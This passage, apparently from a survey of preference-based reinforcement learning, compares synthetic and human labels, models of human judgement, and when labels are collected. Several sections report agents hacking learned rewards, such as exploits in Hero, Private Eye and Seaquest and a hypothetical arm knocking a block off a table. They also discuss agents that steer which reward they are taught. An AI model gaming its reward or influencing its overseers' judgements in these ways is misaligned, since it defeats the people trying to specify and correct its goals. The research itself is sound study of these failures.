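To see how much this matters with limited data, they generated 100 small delivery tasks on grids. For each task, one program labeled pairs of three-step segments by summed reward, and another labeled the same pairs by regret. A learner then fitted a reward function to each set of labels, using the preference model that had produced them. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with and without label noise.

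They also collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people on one delivery task. The participants first learned the rewards as dollar amounts and practised steering the van. On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the typical probability assigned to a person's actual answer was about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

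Both models always led to near-optimal policies on this task when trained on about 180 or more human labels, but with 18 to 90 labels the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

The advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks, because judging by regret requires recognising good decisions. A regret-based oracle is also harder to build. A program can compute V exactly on a small grid, but for a robot arm, researchers would first need a nearly optimal policy to estimate it.

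### When neither segment is better

A driver who arrives early after several risky manoeuvres may be neither better nor worse than one who drives safely and arrives late. An oracle with a single reward has to rank the two trips or call them equal. Human judges can often call a pair incomparable, but most methods discard that answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as information about a conflict between goals.

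Their model gives each trajectory a separate value for each of *d* objectives. For a pair, δ is the list of differences between these values. The four possible answers have the following scores:

- first is better: half the sum of the differences
- second is better: minus half the sum of the differences
- equally good: α
- incomparable: c√d × std(δ) + b

The constants α and *b* set how readily the judge gives the last two answers, and *c* sets how sensitive the judge is to conflict. The standard deviation, std(δ), is large when one trajectory is much better on one objective and much worse on another. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials.

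With two objectives, speed and safety, and with α = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the model gives these results.

| Difference in speed and safety | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | First is better | 94% |
| (0, 0) | Equally good | 48% |
| (4, −4) | Incomparable | 98% |

An oracle that added the two objectives would label both the second and third cases as ties. If the difference were (4, −3.9), a perfect oracle would always choose the first trajectory, even though the conflict is almost as strong.

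Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes the reward harder to fit because the loss for that answer is not convex. The loss is 0.02 at both (4, −4) and (−4, 4), the same pair in the opposite order, but 1.74 halfway between them at (0, 0). A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Drago and colleagues prove that every model that behaves sensibly in these extreme cases has this problem. A fitting procedure can therefore settle on a solution that is not the best one. Their model also requires someone to specify the number of objectives in advance.

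### What an oracle takes for granted

Much of this research would be impractical with human labelers. Ten runs with each of the six *B-Pref* teachers, at 2,000 labels a run, would require 120,000 answers. At three to five seconds each, a person would need 100 to 167 hours to label the data for testing one method on one task. With synthetic teachers, researchers can also introduce one kind of error at a time and score the agent exactly, using the reward that produced the labels.

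The reward behind a synthetic oracle has to exist already, and it usually has to be dense. *B-Pref* used only dense rewards because sparse ones would have added the problem of exploration. The experiments therefore mostly cover tasks for which someone has already written a detailed reward, although preference learning is most useful for tasks without one. In language model research, the oracle often uses a reward model trained on human labels instead of a hand-written reward.

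A synthetic oracle also has to judge by a reward that someone chose. That reward can depend on earlier events as well as the current state, as in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), much as a person remembers the start of a clip. But both *Preference Transformer* (2023) and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) warn against treating scripted and human judges as interchangeable.

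Experiments can also favour a method by generating labels the way its model of preference assumes. Knox and colleagues' synthetic test did this for both learners. A matching model does not guarantee success. The learners in *B-Pref* often did poorly with the stochastic teacher, even though it follows the same Bradley–Terry model as they do. But a mismatch can make results worse. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating the rationality level, β, is particularly harmful because the learner then gives too much weight to mistakes.

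The labels alone cannot determine β, because doubling β and halving every reward gives the same probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that estimating β therefore requires a known reward for calibration. Using a single β also means modeling every departure from the reward as random noise, even when judges share a systematic bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β between comparisons according to how reliable each judgment is likely to be.

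## Human labels compared with synthetic labels

Several studies have trained the same algorithm once on human labels and once on labels from an error-free synthetic oracle, which they usually call a scripted teacher. On average, agents trained on human labels score about the same as those trained on the oracle's labels, or somewhat worse. On individual tasks, the gap can exceed 20 points on a 100-point scale in either direction. Most of these scores come from the task's own reward, which the oracle also used to produce its labels, so they don't show which agent a person would prefer.

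### Ten labels from a person or a program

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests its method with both human and synthetic labels on seven fixed datasets. Three datasets, from the widely used D4RL collection, contain recordings of simulated robots hopping or walking. The other four cover Meta-World robot-arm tasks. The method needs only ten labeled pairs per dataset because a program extends their labels to thousands of unlabeled pairs.

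1. A video model, trained earlier on clips of everyday human activities, turns each clip into a list of numbers.
2. The program matches unlabeled clips to labeled ones by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two collections. Here the cost is the distance between the clips' numbers.
3. If one clip in an unlabeled pair matches clips the judge preferred, and the other matches clips the judge rejected, the program labels the first as better. It drops pairs without a clear answer.
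4. A reward model learns from the original and inferred labels, and an algorithm called IQL trains a policy from the recordings.

The researchers reused human labels from *Preference Transformer* for the hopping and walking tasks, and collected labels for the arm tasks from four people without a robotics background. In the table, hopping and walking scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. Scores for the arm tasks are the percentage of successful attempts.

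| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, recordings of a partly trained agent | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, half expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

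The repeated 57.6 seems to be a coincidence, since the paper's main results give the same two averages. The human-versus-scripted table gives a standard deviation of 5.4 for both tasks, but the main results give 7.4 for sweeping. The difference is probably a copying error and doesn't affect the average.

Most of the gap comes from one Walker dataset. Without it, the averages would be 73.7 and 72.9. On that dataset, the human-label score was 90.8, lower than the 100.7 that Luu and colleagues obtained by setting every reward to zero.

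The small number of labels is a more likely cause than their human source. When *Preference Transformer* used 100 labels on the same recordings, a standard reward model led to scores of 108.3 with human labels and 110.0 with scripted ones. With ten labels, one unusual answer is a tenth of the evidence, and it can affect thousands of labels that the program infers.

The comparison also leaves out an eighth dataset, recordings of a partly trained Hopper. The researchers used only human labels for it because they found scripted labels ineffective there, even in large quantities. Leaving it out probably makes scripted labels look better. (In *Preference Transformer*, scripted labels led to scores between 63 and 94 on that dataset, depending on the reward model, so the problem may lie partly in the setup.)

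### Labels from the researchers themselves

The human labels in *Preference Transformer* came from its authors, who were familiar with robotics and reinforcement learning. For each of 12 datasets, they judged between 100 and 1,000 random pairs of three-second clips, and could rate the two clips as equal. The paper reports that labeling took at most ten minutes for most datasets and one to two hours for the rest. The ten-minute figure can't be right for every dataset it covers, because some had 500 pairs, which take 25 minutes to watch even with both clips playing side by side.

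The paper compares the standard reward model, which scores each step separately, with one that takes account of the clip's history. In the new model, the reward r̂_t at step *t* depends on everything in the clip up to that step. A weight w_t, which depends on the whole clip, sets how much the step matters. The probability of preferring the first clip is the logistic function of

Σ w_t r̂_t (first clip) − Σ w_t r̂_t (second clip).

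In a clip of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weight peaked when the robot flipped onto its back. The table gives average IQL scores for each group of four datasets.

| Tasks | Task's own reward | Standard model: scripted / human | History-based model: scripted / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the way through a maze | 59 | 26 / 20 | 50 / 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 80 / 62 | 80 / 84 |
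| Lifting a cube or moving a can | 79 | 77 / 73 | 78 / 75 |

With the standard model, human labels led to lower averages than scripted labels in all three groups. With the history-based model, the gaps were small. On hopping and walking, the two models did equally well with scripted labels but differed by more than 20 points with human ones. The human labels may therefore have contained information that the standard model couldn't represent, although the history-based model may also have been less affected by mistakes in them.

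Results differ widely between datasets in ways that are not visible in the averages. For the large maze, the history-based model scored 19 points higher with human labels than with scripted labels on one dataset and 25 points lower on another.

### Labels from a crowd

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 people with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research to label pairs. Each person received a task description and five example judgments with explanations. The researchers included pairs that experts had already labeled, and discarded workers' labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.

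In a test on a simulated left turn in traffic, workers who had the examples and passed the filter agreed with the experts 98% of the time. This figure doesn't measure agreement with the task's own reward. The filter can also remove people who understand the task but whose standards differ from the researchers'.

On 24 D4RL datasets, with IQL and the standard reward model, crowd labels gave slightly lower average scores than scripted labels: 73 versus 74 for walking, hopping and running; 56 versus 59 for mazes; and 49 versus 53 for a robotic hand. One hammering dataset accounts for nearly all the difference on the hand tasks.

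The choice of algorithm could matter more than the source of the labels. With the TD3BC algorithm on the walking, hopping and running tasks, using crowd labels instead of synthetic ones lowered the average score from 75 to 52 with the standard reward model but raised it from 63 to 72 with a history-based one. Each result averages only three runs per dataset.

The crowd did better on Atari, where Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five games and trained agents from recordings.

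| Game | Game's own reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

The differences between scripted and crowd labels on Boxing, Enduro and Pong are small compared with the variation between runs. The gain on Breakout is large, but the gain on Qbert is less certain because the three scripted runs varied a lot. The single Qbert run with human labels in 2017 never got past the first level, but that agent learned by playing. The researchers suggest that people notice details the game's score omits, but did not test this.

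The researchers also compared a hand-designed reward with both kinds of label on three driving tasks. The reward had eight parts, including a bonus for reaching the destination and penalties for collisions and lane changes, and they revised it several times. Agents trained on it succeeded in 70% of attempts on average, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 71% for crowd labels. The advantage of crowd labels over the hand-designed reward came from the left turn, where the success rates were 70% and 53%. In one example, the agent trained on the hand-designed reward hit the car in front, while the agent trained on crowd labels stopped and waited.

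### Why people and programs choose differently

A synthetic oracle adds up numbers that a person may not be able to see. The reward for hopping and walking includes a penalty for effort, and the instructions in *Preference Transformer* say that the robot should use little energy. But the human judges saw only video, which doesn't show torque.

People also care about things the reward leaves out. The same instructions told judges to mark down a walking robot that was about to fall or used only one leg, even if it travelled further. In one maze example, the scripted teacher chose the robot nearer the goal, while the human judge chose the other because the first had flipped over. *Preference Transformer* reports that disagreement rates between human and scripted teachers were quite high across all tasks.

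A judge may also be wrong about what the agent can do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which a risky move leads to a position from which the agent could win or lose. A judge who expects skilled play prefers the risky move to a safe one. If the agent would lose from that position more than half the time, following the judge's preference leads to a worse policy. This can happen even if the judge wants the same outcome as the researchers and saw the clip correctly.

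People also disagree with one another. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two collections of human judgments on language model answers, and in one of them annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 in that collection and 0.39 in the other. These figures may not apply to robots, where it can be more obvious which clip is better.

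In *Decomposition and Foresight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly compare the choices of human and simulated teachers, and the behavior of the resulting agents. They built HPBRL, a system that learns from human preferences, and ran a between-subjects study with 18 users, each of whom took part in only one condition. A study of this size would reliably detect only large differences. With two groups of nine, for example, the group averages would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detection.

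### Telling mistakes from a different goal

When a person and an oracle disagree, the person may have made a mistake or may want something that the task's own reward doesn't measure. Either can lower the agent's score, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Three checks on the labels would help:

- *Ask the same person again.* A careless mistake will often change on a second viewing, while a preference for a steady gait should persist.
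- *See which pairs cause disagreement.* Mistakes should be most common when the two clips are almost equally good. Frequent disagreement on pairs with very different total rewards suggests a different goal.
- *Ask several people.* If they agree with one another but not with the oracle, careless mistakes are an unlikely explanation. They could still share a misperception, like the evaluators in 2017 who thought a robot hand was grasping an object.

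The overall disagreement rate can also help show whether disagreements are random mistakes. If a person labeled many pairs and contradicted the task's own reward on 60% of them, random mistakes would be a poor explanation, because answering at random would contradict it only about half the time. The person might be using a different standard, or the labels might have been recorded incorrectly.

Researchers can also fix the goal in advance, as Knox and colleagues did in their delivery study, and check people's answers against a known reward. Even then, people can apply the same reward in different ways, for example by judging the decisions in a clip instead of adding up its rewards.

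### Changing how people answer

Most researchers address this problem by looking for a model that better describes human preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), instead try to make people's answers fit the model an algorithm already uses. They aim to change how people apply a reward without changing what those people value.

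In one of their games, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gets 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose it starts six moves from the goal. In one three-move clip it collects two coins but ends nine moves away, and in another it drives straight towards the goal. The rewards sum to −1 and −3, so a judge who goes by total reward prefers the first clip with a probability of 88%. The first clip has a regret of 4 and the second a regret of 0, so a judge who goes by regret prefers the second with a probability of 98%. The two judges usually disagree, even though both use the same reward and neither makes a mistake.

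The study tests three ways of moving people towards one of these models.

| Condition | What changes | Effect on the fit to the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | The screen shows each clip's summed reward or regret | Close fit with either model |
| Trained | People learn to apply one of the models before they judge | Close fit with either model |
| Question | Only the wording of the question changes | Better fit, but significant only for particular models in particular settings |

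The privileged condition shows what is possible when people have the necessary numbers, but researchers can calculate those numbers only if they already know the reward. Training and rewording don't have this limitation. However, when people in a follow-up experiment had to apply their training to a new task, their answers did not conform to one model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have been too tiring.

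These results give reason to doubt that labels directly measure what people want. They also suggest that some of the gap between human and synthetic labels could depend on the labeling interface.

### How to score an agent trained on human labels

Scoring agents by the task's own reward favours those trained on the scripted teacher's labels. Suppose one walking robot covers 10 metres with a limp and another covers 9 metres with a steady gait. People who were told to mark down abnormal walking prefer the steady one, and an agent trained on their labels may learn to walk that way. If the benchmark mainly rewards forward speed, this agent scores lower because it learned the gait people preferred.

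The same problem affects tests of the reward model. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses the correlation between learned rewards and the environment's rewards as a proxy for how well the model follows the preference labels. This proxy is reasonable if the labels came from the environment's reward. With human labels, a model that correctly learned to penalise limping could have a lower correlation than one that ignored limping.

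When human labels do better despite this bias, as on Breakout, the result is more convincing. Success rates are also less biased than total reward if everyone agrees on what counts as success, though they don't measure how the robot completed the task. The small gaps on the arm tasks and the crowd's result on the left turn are therefore more informative than the large drop on Walker.

Blind ratings of the trained agents' behaviour could fill this gap. Researchers would train one agent on human labels and another on scripted labels for the same pairs, then show videos of both to new raters who don't know which is which. If the raters preferred the agent trained on human labels even though it scored lower on the task's own reward, that reward probably missed something they cared about. If they preferred the other agent, mistaken labels or a poor reward model would more likely explain the lower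 score.

Existing ratings were collected to answer different questions. In *Preference Transformer*, evaluators compared anonymised maze runs in 40 trials and favoured agents trained with the history-based model over those trained with the alternatives. But the evaluators were again the authors, and all the agents had learned from human labels. Yuan and colleagues asked five people to pick the most and least human-like of three walking clips, to check whether an agent could follow a setting for human-like movement. All five identified the most human-like clip correctly, and four identified the least human-like one.

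A direct test would need more ratings than either study collected. If people preferred one agent 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. Raters would also miss anything the video doesn't show, so researchers would still need to measure energy use, falls and task success separately.

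## Comparisons collected before training and during training

Collecting every comparison before training led to odd behaviour in the 2017 experiments, such as endless rallies in Pong, even though the agents could still act in the environment. Later experiments help explain why. An agent that keeps training on a fixed reward model can find behaviour that the model scores too highly, and new labels can correct this only if someone is still judging. Labels given during training also seem to help more when they cover the agent's recent behaviour. However, collecting labels during training may require judges to be available for days, and an agent might influence what it is taught.

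### Comparisons and demonstrations in nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues studied six of the 2017 games and three that need much more exploration (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). To help the agent explore, they added demonstrations, recordings of an expert playing three to nine episodes of each game.

1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations and then plays on its own.
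2. The judge compares 500 random pairs of 25-step clips from this play, and the program fits a reward model to the labels.
3. The agent trains for 100,000 steps on the model's reward. The judge compares clips from those steps, and the program updates the model.
4. The program repeats step 3 until it has done 500 rounds, asking for fewer labels as training goes on. By the end, the judge has given 6,800 labels.

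Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many labels. Most of the labels came from a synthetic oracle that used the game score.

Demonstrations and comparisons together beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons without demonstrations. Rewards are rare in these games, so most pairs of clips contain none and the oracle labels them equal.

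The table compares agents trained on 6,800 oracle labels with agents trained on the game's own reward. Both groups had demonstrations. For the first group, the program also generated some labels automatically by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

| Game | Learned reward | Game's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
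| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The judge saw less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the learned reward did worse in seven games. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine to the surface. The researchers had replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, which the agent could more than offset by shooting enemies for longer.

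Contractors also labeled clips for agents that had demonstrations but no automatic labels. Human labels did better than the oracle's only in BeamRider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as good in most other games. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from losing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes. Mistakes at similar rates in the oracle's labels hurt performance little in most games, but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

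### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

To test the reward models themselves, Ibarz and colleagues took the one from the most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent therefore started with a reward model already trained on 6,800 labels from the whole of the earlier agent's training.

Training an agent with a frozen reward model did not work significantly better in any game than training the agent and the reward model together. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had exploited flaws in the reward model. The comparison used the best reward model for each game, which should have favoured the frozen models.

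Part of the problem may be that the learned rewards are mistimed. They generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. For example, if a model gives its reward slightly before the agent completes a useful action, the agent could earn that reward repeatedly by approaching and retreating, without ever completing the action.

Reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. While the judge was still giving labels, scores sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

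### How fresh labels correct the reward

A hypothetical version of the block-pushing task shows how such an exploit could arise and how new labels could remove it.

1. The first clips show the arm pushing gently. Faster pushes bring the block closer to the target, so they win comparisons, and the reward model learns to reward speed.
2. The agent trains on this reward and pushes harder. Its clips now show speeds that no labeled clip contained, so the model has to extrapolate.
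3. Eventually the arm knocks the block off the table. The model gives this clip a total of 5 and a gentle push a total of 1, so the agent learns to hit the block hard more often.
4. The judge compares the two clips and prefers the gentle push. The model had given that answer a probability of only 1.8%, so the loss is 4.0 and the label changes the model a lot.

If the judge stops labelling before step 4, nothing corrects the model and the agent keeps knocking the block off the table. If the judge continues, an exploit becomes easier to catch as it spreads, because more random pairs compare it with another behaviour. About 2% of pairs do so when 1% of recent clips show the exploit, and 42% do when 30% of clips show it.

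*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a theoretical result that a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret once the agent's behaviour has changed. *PrefPI* (2026) studies steering a policy towards behaviour far from its starting point, so it updates its reward models with new preferences at every iteration.

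### Rewards that fail to train a new agent

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) examined whether an agent's success shows that its reward model is good. They used a synthetic oracle and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They gave every reward model 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds but varied how long the agent trained between rounds, so that its total experience ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they fitted ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new agents on each.

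Longer training between rounds made the original agents better but the new agents worse. With 1 million steps between rounds, the labeled clips ranged from poor to good running. With 8 million, most showed good running, because the original agent had become skilled before most of the clips were collected. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on such clips learns too little about the transition from bad running to good, so it guides an agent that starts with random movements poorly. This explanation fits their data, but they did not test it separately.

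The effect did not appear in a small grid world, where the new agents performed about the same after longer training. In a larger grid with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room, and the labels covered little of the outer one. A single reward model sometimes gave high rewards there by mistake. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original, probably because the models made different mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues used only one reward model per agent, so averaging several might have reduced their failures too. However, results from a grid world are weak evidence about Atari.

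The failure matters more to someone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm than to someone who needs only the trained agent and can discard the reward model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports better results for flawed rewards that its method repaired with feedback. New agents trained on these rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new agent trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair.

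### Labels on behaviour the agent has left behind

Comparisons collected during training may still concern the agent's old behaviour. PEBBLE stores past behaviour and can select clips from any of it for comparison. If the arm now reaches the block every time, comparing two old clips of it waving in the air may improve the reward model without helping the agent push. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this mismatch explains why elaborate rules for choosing pairs often do little better than random choice. *LEMUR* (2026) likewise found only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs when the number and length of queries stayed the same.

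Hu and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in a task where a point has to cross a square to reach a goal. With eight labels in total, random selection and selection by disagreement between reward models both often picked segments away from the agent's current routes. Selecting recent segments led to better performance.

The full method, QPA, changes PEBBLE in three ways. It draws queries only from recent episodes, usually the last ten. Half of the experience used to train the agent's value estimates also comes from those episodes. Finally, QPA cuts each labeled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label. The table gives average final scores over five runs, with the same number of labels for each preference method.

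| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped walking, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer, 3,000 (% success) | 58 | 47 | 65 | 92 |
| Opening a door, 3,000 (% success) | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

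QPA had the highest average of the three preference methods on every task, though on the arm tasks its lead over PEBBLE was small compared with the variation between runs. The table doesn't separate out how much of the gain came from querying recent behaviour. In a separate test, adding only that change to PEBBLE still gave a large improvement on Walker and Cheetah. QPA did worse when 20% or 50% of its queries were drawn from the whole store of past behaviour instead.

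Hu and colleagues also give a bound that explains the idea. If the learned reward is wrong by ε on average in the situations the current policy visits, and the agent's estimate of long-run value under that reward is wrong by α, then the total error in the value estimate is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α.

With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to 1 to the error in the value estimate. The bound leaves out reward errors in situations the policy never visits, but an agent also needs to know whether actions it does not yet take would be better. QPA relies on SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, to produce new behaviour, and it did worse without the bonus.

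Hu and colleagues evaluated only agents trained alongside their reward models. Labels on behaviour close to the current agent's may help that agent most, but McKinney and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model also needs many labels on poor behaviour if it is to be reused to train new agents.

### Timing with a fixed number of labels

Several of these experiments hold the number of labels constant, but few change only the timing. McKinney and colleagues also changed how much experience the agent had. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, every method received labels at the same times, but the age of the clips differed. *B-Pref* varied only the schedule, and delivering labels faster or slower made little difference on most tasks. Collecting all the labels first, as in the 2017 test, had a much larger effect. The exact rate may therefore matter less than whether some labels arrive after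 the agent's behaviour has changed.

Hu and colleagues saw a related pattern on Quadruped. QPA at first learned faster than SAC trained on the task's own reward, but it stopped improving once the labels ended. With more labels, spread throughout training, QPA scored higher than SAC on the running task. This run changed both the number of labels and their timing, so it doesn't show which caused the improvement.

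Recent methods still use different schedules. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which uses ratings instead of comparisons, collects feedback often at first and less often later. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) spreads its queries over all of training and uses the same label totals as PEBBLE. But it trains the policy without a separate reward model, so comparing the two methods' results would not isolate the effect of timing.

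### A changing reward and a judge on call

Updating the reward model during training changes the goal the agent is learning to achieve. *Dual-Force* (2025), which uses recorded data to train agents to behave in diverse ways, warns that repeatedly fitting value estimates to a changing reward can destabilise training.

The usual remedy is relabelling, as in PEBBLE and in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge. Ibarz and colleagues also kept the reward model fixed within each round of 100,000 steps. None of the agents with frozen reward models did significantly better than those with changing ones, which suggests that the changes were no longer doing serious harm.

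The demand on people's time is harder to avoid. In the Atari experiments, contractors labeled clips about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. At that pace, 500 rounds take about ten days and 42 sessions. After the initial 500 labels, a session averages 150 labels, which takes 12 minutes at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. Judging takes only about nine hours in total, but someone has to be available day and night. Between sessions the agent trains for 1.2 million steps, during which an exploit can spread unnoticed.

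For language models, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) states that repeatedly collecting comparisons from human annotators is often intractable. It instead adapts the reward model to the policy's new answers without new labels.

### Agents that influence what they are taught

If an agent's behaviour affects the labels, it also affects the reward the agent will later receive. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that takes this into account and maximises the reward function it expects to end up with.

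In the paper's main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of the first parent it asks. In a small grid-world version, the agent earns 10 for reaching the money if the right career is banking, or 1 for reaching the stethoscope if it is medicine, and every step subtracts 0.1. The father is closer than the mother, but the mother's answer counts as correct. The experiment compares a standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is the career the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her.

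| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

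When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent gains by not asking. Until it asks, it treats the two careers as equally likely, so it values the money at 5. After asking, it could get at most 1, for the stethoscope.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. They call it uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. Whichever it chooses, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50%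 chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can still influence its reward by choosing the easier task of losing on purpose.

These results apply less directly to the Atari agents, which trained on the current reward model and were not rewarded for changing later labels. Such an agent can still mislead a judge by accident, as the robot hand in front of the camera did. A more capable agent that could predict its judge's answers would be more like the agents in the grid world.

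An agent cannot influence labels that people gave before it started to act. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point with a reward written in an envelope. The agent cannot affect what someone wrote an hour ago, but it could write its own reward if the instruction refers to an hour from now. They also expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. Collecting every label in advance would prevent this kind of influence, but it would also prevent the judge from correcting loopholes like those in Hero and Private Eye.

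## Experiments on fixed datasets

When judges gave every label in advance, agents often went wrong because they kept acting and found behaviour that nobody had judged. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset doesn't act during training, so it has fewer chances to exploit a flawed reward. But it can also do well for reasons unrelated to the reward. On many standard datasets, agents trained with a reward of zero score about as well as those trained with the task's own reward. Some newer experiments therefore use datasets on which agents trained with a useless reward fail.

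### Why the agent stays close to the recordings

An agent that learns only from recordings can't test its own estimates. Suppose the recordings contain only gentle pushes of a block, worth about 5 each, and the agent's neural network estimates that a hard strike is worth 8. The agent would learn to hit the block hard. Trying the strike on a robot would knock the block off the table and lead the agent to lower its estimate, but it has only the recordings.

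Algorithms for offline reinforcement learning therefore favour actions that resemble the recorded ones. Some lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, which is the pessimism in the theoretical results. Others imitate the recordings but give more weight to actions that led to high returns. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), for example, looks for the policy π with the highest average, over all recorded steps, of

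log π(a|s) × exp((R − V(s)) / β).

Here R is the return that followed action *a* in state *s*, V(s) is the average return from that state, and β controls how strongly the weights depend on the returns. If every reward is zero, R and V are zero and every weight is 1. AWR then copies the recorded actions, which is called behavioural cloning. If an expert made the recordings, copying them can be enough to perform well.

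A constant reward can teach the agent more than a zero reward does. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1, and a hopping robot starting from the same position falls after 20 steps in one recording but keeps going for 100 in another. V is then 60. With β = 20, the weights are 0.14 and 7.4, so AWR copies the longer run about 55 times as strongly, and the agent learns not to fall.

### Training with a reward of zero

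Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much the reward matters on 17 datasets from the D4RL collection. They trained AWR on the task's own reward, on zero, and on a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. They then compared the results, including the score of a random policy, using

degradation = max(G − B, 0) / (G − W) × 100%.

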